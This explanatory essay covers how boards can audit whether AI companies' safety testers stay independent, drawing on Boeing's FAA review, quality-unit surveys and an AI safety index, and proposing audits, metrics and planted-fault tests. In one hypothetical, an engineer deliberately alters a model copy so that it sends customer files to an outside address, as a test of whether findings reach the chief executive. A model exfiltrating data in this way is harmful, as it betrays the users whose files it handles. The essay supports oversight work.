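An expert panel examined Boeing's new management structure for its FAA-authorised inspectors by interviewing more than 250 people, analysing seven staff surveys and reading over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, February 2024), said that some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the changes were working, Boeing supplied none.

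At Boeing, managers who set an employee's pay could also investigate her safety reports, so some staff hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation. Employees doubted that the company's confidential reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the FAA-appointed panel couldn't establish whether managers recorded and resolved the concerns they heard. Some inspectors described changes in how their bosses behaved and new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others said they didn't get an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

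These interviews are good evidence that staff were afraid, but they don't show how often Boeing punished anyone. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA later proposed a penalty for violations that occurred during the panel's last months of work.

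An older survey suggests a similar gap in quality units. The consulting firm QxP surveyed 400 industry executives, including managers and quality assurance and regulatory staff. Roughly 79% strongly agreed that the quality unit's reporting structure should be isolated so that it could decide independently, but only 39% agreed that its decisions were fully independent of all company operations, according to FDAnews' *Disconnect Between Management, Quality Control Unit Possible Source of Warning Letters*. About 65% said their unit lacked adequate resources, though executives were much more likely than quality staff to think it had enough.

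The article is undated but probably appeared before mid-2016, and it paraphrases the survey's questions. It describes the respondents as working for drug companies, while a nearly identical article, FDAnews' *Disconnect Between Management, QCU Possible Source of Warning Letters*, describes them as device company executives. The 40-point difference also does not measure lost independence, because one question was about what should happen and the other was about what did happen.

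Other surveys have found a similar difference between ranks. CMSWire's *Building a Results-Driven Culture of Quality* reports that in a 2014 survey across many industries, 75% of top executives thought their organisation had a comprehensive culture of quality, compared with 59% of all respondents and less than half of those with "quality" in their job titles. The survey's own report, ASQ's *Culture of Quality* (2014), noted that opinions generally worsened with distance from the top. *Quality Culture Survey Report* (Patel, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that executives in the drug industry were also more optimistic than other respondents. Quality staff would know if they were being ignored, though they may also be gloomier because they spend their days looking at faults.

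The nearest equivalent for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence from before early June. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, and the other five got a D− or an F. Three companies said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers without approval. But the reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on investigation standards and checking whether their reporting systems worked.

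The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relied on public documents and on survey answers from five of the nine companies. It didn't inspect any of the companies, so some low scores may reflect what a company keeps private.

### A review in five steps

Suppose the board asks an auditor to review the past year. A director or outside reviewer with the same access could do the same work.

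She starts by collecting the release records and checking the safety team's list against the server log of which model version went live and when. If the log shows 32 releases and the safety team has files on 30, two went out without a recorded decision. She also asks for records of launches the company cancelled and models that only employees used.

Drug regulation is a good guide to what belongs in the file. Under the FDA's December 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, an email authorising the release of a batch is an official record, so the auditor should collect emails and chat messages as well as signed forms. Test results also stay in the file that the quality unit sees, even if the company had a sound reason to disregard them. The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until it gives the desired result. If a model has a 20% chance of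 passing a noisy test, developers who run the test five times have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The auditor therefore needs the testing system's own list of runs, including any that someone stopped partway.

Next, she picks 20 adverse findings from the raw logs, perhaps the ten most serious and ten at random, and traces each to its outcome. She writes down the tester's original words, each later version, who changed it and what the company did. The file should give the reason for each change, which may be innocent, such as a developer correcting a tester's mistake. If managers softened one finding in ten, her ten random picks have about a 65% chance of including at least one softened finding. Starting from the final reports would be easier but much less useful, because they won't contain findings that somebody removed.

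She then interviews testers one at a time, without their managers. She chooses the names herself, includes people who have left or who work in smaller offices, and asks whether anyone briefed them. She also asks when they last thought a model wasn't ready, whom they told, what happened next, and who wrote their last performance review. She will learn more from these questions than from asking "Do you feel independent?" In a team of eight, a distinctive quotation can identify the speaker, so she reports a point only if several people made it or the speaker agrees.

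For each major release, she compares the planned testing time with the actual time, counting from the day testers could run the version meant for release. If the plan allowed 20 working days and they had 12, she finds out which tests they cut short or dropped, since a shorter test is more likely to miss a rare failure. She also checks when employees began using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after broad internal use had begun.

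The auditor should compare the tested version with the released one herself, because a company's own answer can be confusing. In a survey, Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had described all changes made after the final safety tests, but added that the summary published with Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't mentioned some very minor ones. It also pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model.

Finally, she reconstructs every override, since there should be few enough that she doesn't need a sample. She looks for any release that went ahead with a failed or missing test, whatever the company called it. Suppose nine of the 30 releases in the safety team's files had such a test. The developers fixed five of the models, which then passed a retest, and executives signed overrides for two. That leaves two overrides that nobody recorded. Perhaps someone raised the limit after seeing the result, or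 renamed the launch a "preview".

She also asks when the head of safety learned of each decision. FAA staff told the Boeing panel that the agency's managers had in some cases made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own inspectors, without consulting either.

### Six measures to follow between reviews

Between reviews, the board can track a few figures. Several resemble questions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which prosecutors use to judge whether a company's compliance programme exists only on paper. For example, prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal, how many compliance staff have left, and whether the company has refused the compliance team's requests for resources.

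| Measure | Possible warning sign | How it can mislead | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | None for a long time | Testers may have got problems fixed earlier | Place trivial holds and lift them the same day |
| Changes required before release | A fall as models become more capable | Developers may be building safer models | Count small changes in wording |
| Overrides | A rise, or the same executive each time | There are none if nobody dares to place a hold | Press the head of safety to lift the hold herself |
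| Share of planned tests finished | A fall before important launches | One missing test may matter more than the other 29 | Plan fewer or easier tests |
| Time from finding to decision-maker | Longer delays close to a launch | A vague summary can arrive quickly | Start the clock when a manager approves the finding |
| Staff turnover | Testers leave faster than researchers | People may stay only until their shares vest | Record departures from the team as transfers |

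The board should see the longest delay in findings reaching the chief executive as well as the average, because an average can hide one long delay. If nine findings take a day each and the tenth takes 30 days, the average is about four days. Turnover is hard to interpret in a small team because one departure changes the rate so much. If three of 12 testers leave in a year, turnover is 25%, but one fewer departure would have made it 17%.

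The board should keep these figures out of anyone's bonus, because each is easy to improve without improving safety. It should also avoid measures that count only activity. Boeing tracked how many employees had completed its safety training, but not whether they had learned anything.

### Thirty releases without a hold

Suppose 10% of releases deserve a hold and a reliable team always places one when it should. If the team reviews 30 releases that are independent of one another, the chance that it places no holds is

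0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. A board that sees no holds in 30 releases should therefore ask why.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of releases deserve a hold, and nobody knows the true rate. If it is only 3%, a reliable team has a 40% chance of placing no holds in 30 releases. The releases also may not be independent. If all 30 are versions of three models, and versions of the same model share its faults, the chance at the 10% rate is closer to 0.9^3, or 73%.

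A board's earlier opinion of the team also matters. Suppose the board saw an 80% chance that the team was reliable and a 20% chance that it had stopped placing holds altogether. After 30 independent releases without a hold, the board should raise that 20% to about 85% if 10% of releases deserve a hold, but only to 38% if 3% do.

Zero holds also does not necessarily mean the team has lost independence, because it may have done its work before the formal review. Testers who work beside the developers can get a fault fixed months before launch, and executives may withdraw a risky launch before a hold is needed. In either case, the releases that reach the final review are safer than the ones the company first planned.

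If a safety team has never formally held a launch, records from before the review can show whether its testing still affected launches. If testers got problems fixed early, the developers' issue tracker will contain adverse findings, each followed by a change to the model and a passing retest. If executives withdrew risky launches, the launch calendar will show them, with reasons written at the time. Suppose a company planned 35 launches and dropped five after bad test results. Safety testing then stopped 14% of them, although the official number of holds is zero. If both records are nearly empty, the testers are either finding very little or not writing it down, and the auditor should check the raw logs.

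### Tests with a known answer

An auditor can test how the company handles bad news by inserting an adverse finding and checking whether it reaches the decision-maker unchanged. The U.S. Department of Justice suggests a similar test for whistleblower hotlines, "tracking a report from start to finish".

Suppose an engineer secretly alters a copy of a model so that it sometimes sends customer files to an outside address. A tester puts it through the usual tests and writes:

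> The model sent files to an outside address in 7 of 150 tasks. The limit is one. Not ready for release.

Four days later, the chief executive reads:

> Some data-handling issues remain in unusual cases. Work on these is under way.

The finding arrived, but without the numbers, the limit or the recommendation. The auditor can compare the drafts to see who removed them.

Altering a model is better than inventing a result, because the tester finds a real fault and nobody has to write false data. The fault should be moderately serious, so that someone might be tempted to tone down the finding. Managers would probably forward a more alarming report, such as one that a model had tried to shut down a power station.

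The board's safety committee should consent in writing. The company should also tell staff once a year that such tests happen, without giving dates, and promise not to discipline anyone over a single result. Otherwise, people may feel the auditor is trying to trap them, and they'll be less open with her in interviews.

Only the committee's chair, the auditor and the engineer need to know about a test. They can't tell the chief executive, because the auditor is checking her response, among other things. Before the test begins, the auditor gives the chair a sealed description of the fault and an end date. The altered copy stays in an isolated environment with made-up customer files. If someone is about to delay a real launch or call the authorities because of the finding, the auditor reveals the test at once. Afterwards, the auditor labels the records as coming from a test and keeps them.

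If an employee costs $400,000 a year, two people working for two weeks to prepare the model cost about $31,000. Ten working days for the staff who look into the finding add about $15,000. The loss of trust may matter more than the money, since people who expect frequent tests may assume that a real alarm is another test. Testing once or twice a year is probably enough.

Two inserted findings are too few to show that the process is reliable. If managers distort a fifth of findings, both will still arrive intact 64% of the time. A distorted finding is much more informative, because it gives the auditor a specific change to investigate.

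### What to do when independence has eroded

One softened report may only reflect a busy manager's bad judgement. An unrecorded override, or several reports that the same person softened just before launches, needs a stronger response.

The auditor should secure the emails and logs before anyone under review hears about the problem. The board then freezes decisions that depend on the affected reports. For example, if one manager edited all the findings on hacking, releases that rely on those findings wait until somebody else has read the raw results, but unrelated changes can go ahead. During the freeze, testers send their findings straight to the board's safety committee, and staff can still withdraw a model or turn off a capability.

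The auditor next turns to past releases, working back to the last finding that clearly reached its recipients unaltered. If that was in March and the company has made 14 releases since, people who had no part in those release decisions reread the raw results for all 14, starting with the models that could do the most harm, and repeat any doubtful tests. The FDA similarly recommends that drug companies with unreliable data determine the extent and cause of the problem, assess its possible effects and, where appropriate, bring in an outside auditor.

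If a released model should have failed, the company restricts or withdraws it, as it would if the model failed today. If the company has published the weights, it can only warn users and the authorities and help them limit the damage. For the most serious failures, the board can require an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before it ends the freeze, much as the drug decrees required certification before shipping resumed.

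Whoever controlled the reports should lose that control immediately, even if the facts are still unclear. The FDA advises drug companies that the remedy may include removing the people responsible from positions where they can influence the data. But the manager who controlled the reports may have softened them because the head of research complained whenever they were blunt. A replacement who answers to the head of research would soon do the same, so the board also has to remove the head of research's control over the reports and let the head of safety choose the replacement.

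Three months later, the auditor should trace another ten findings and ask the testers whom they really report to.
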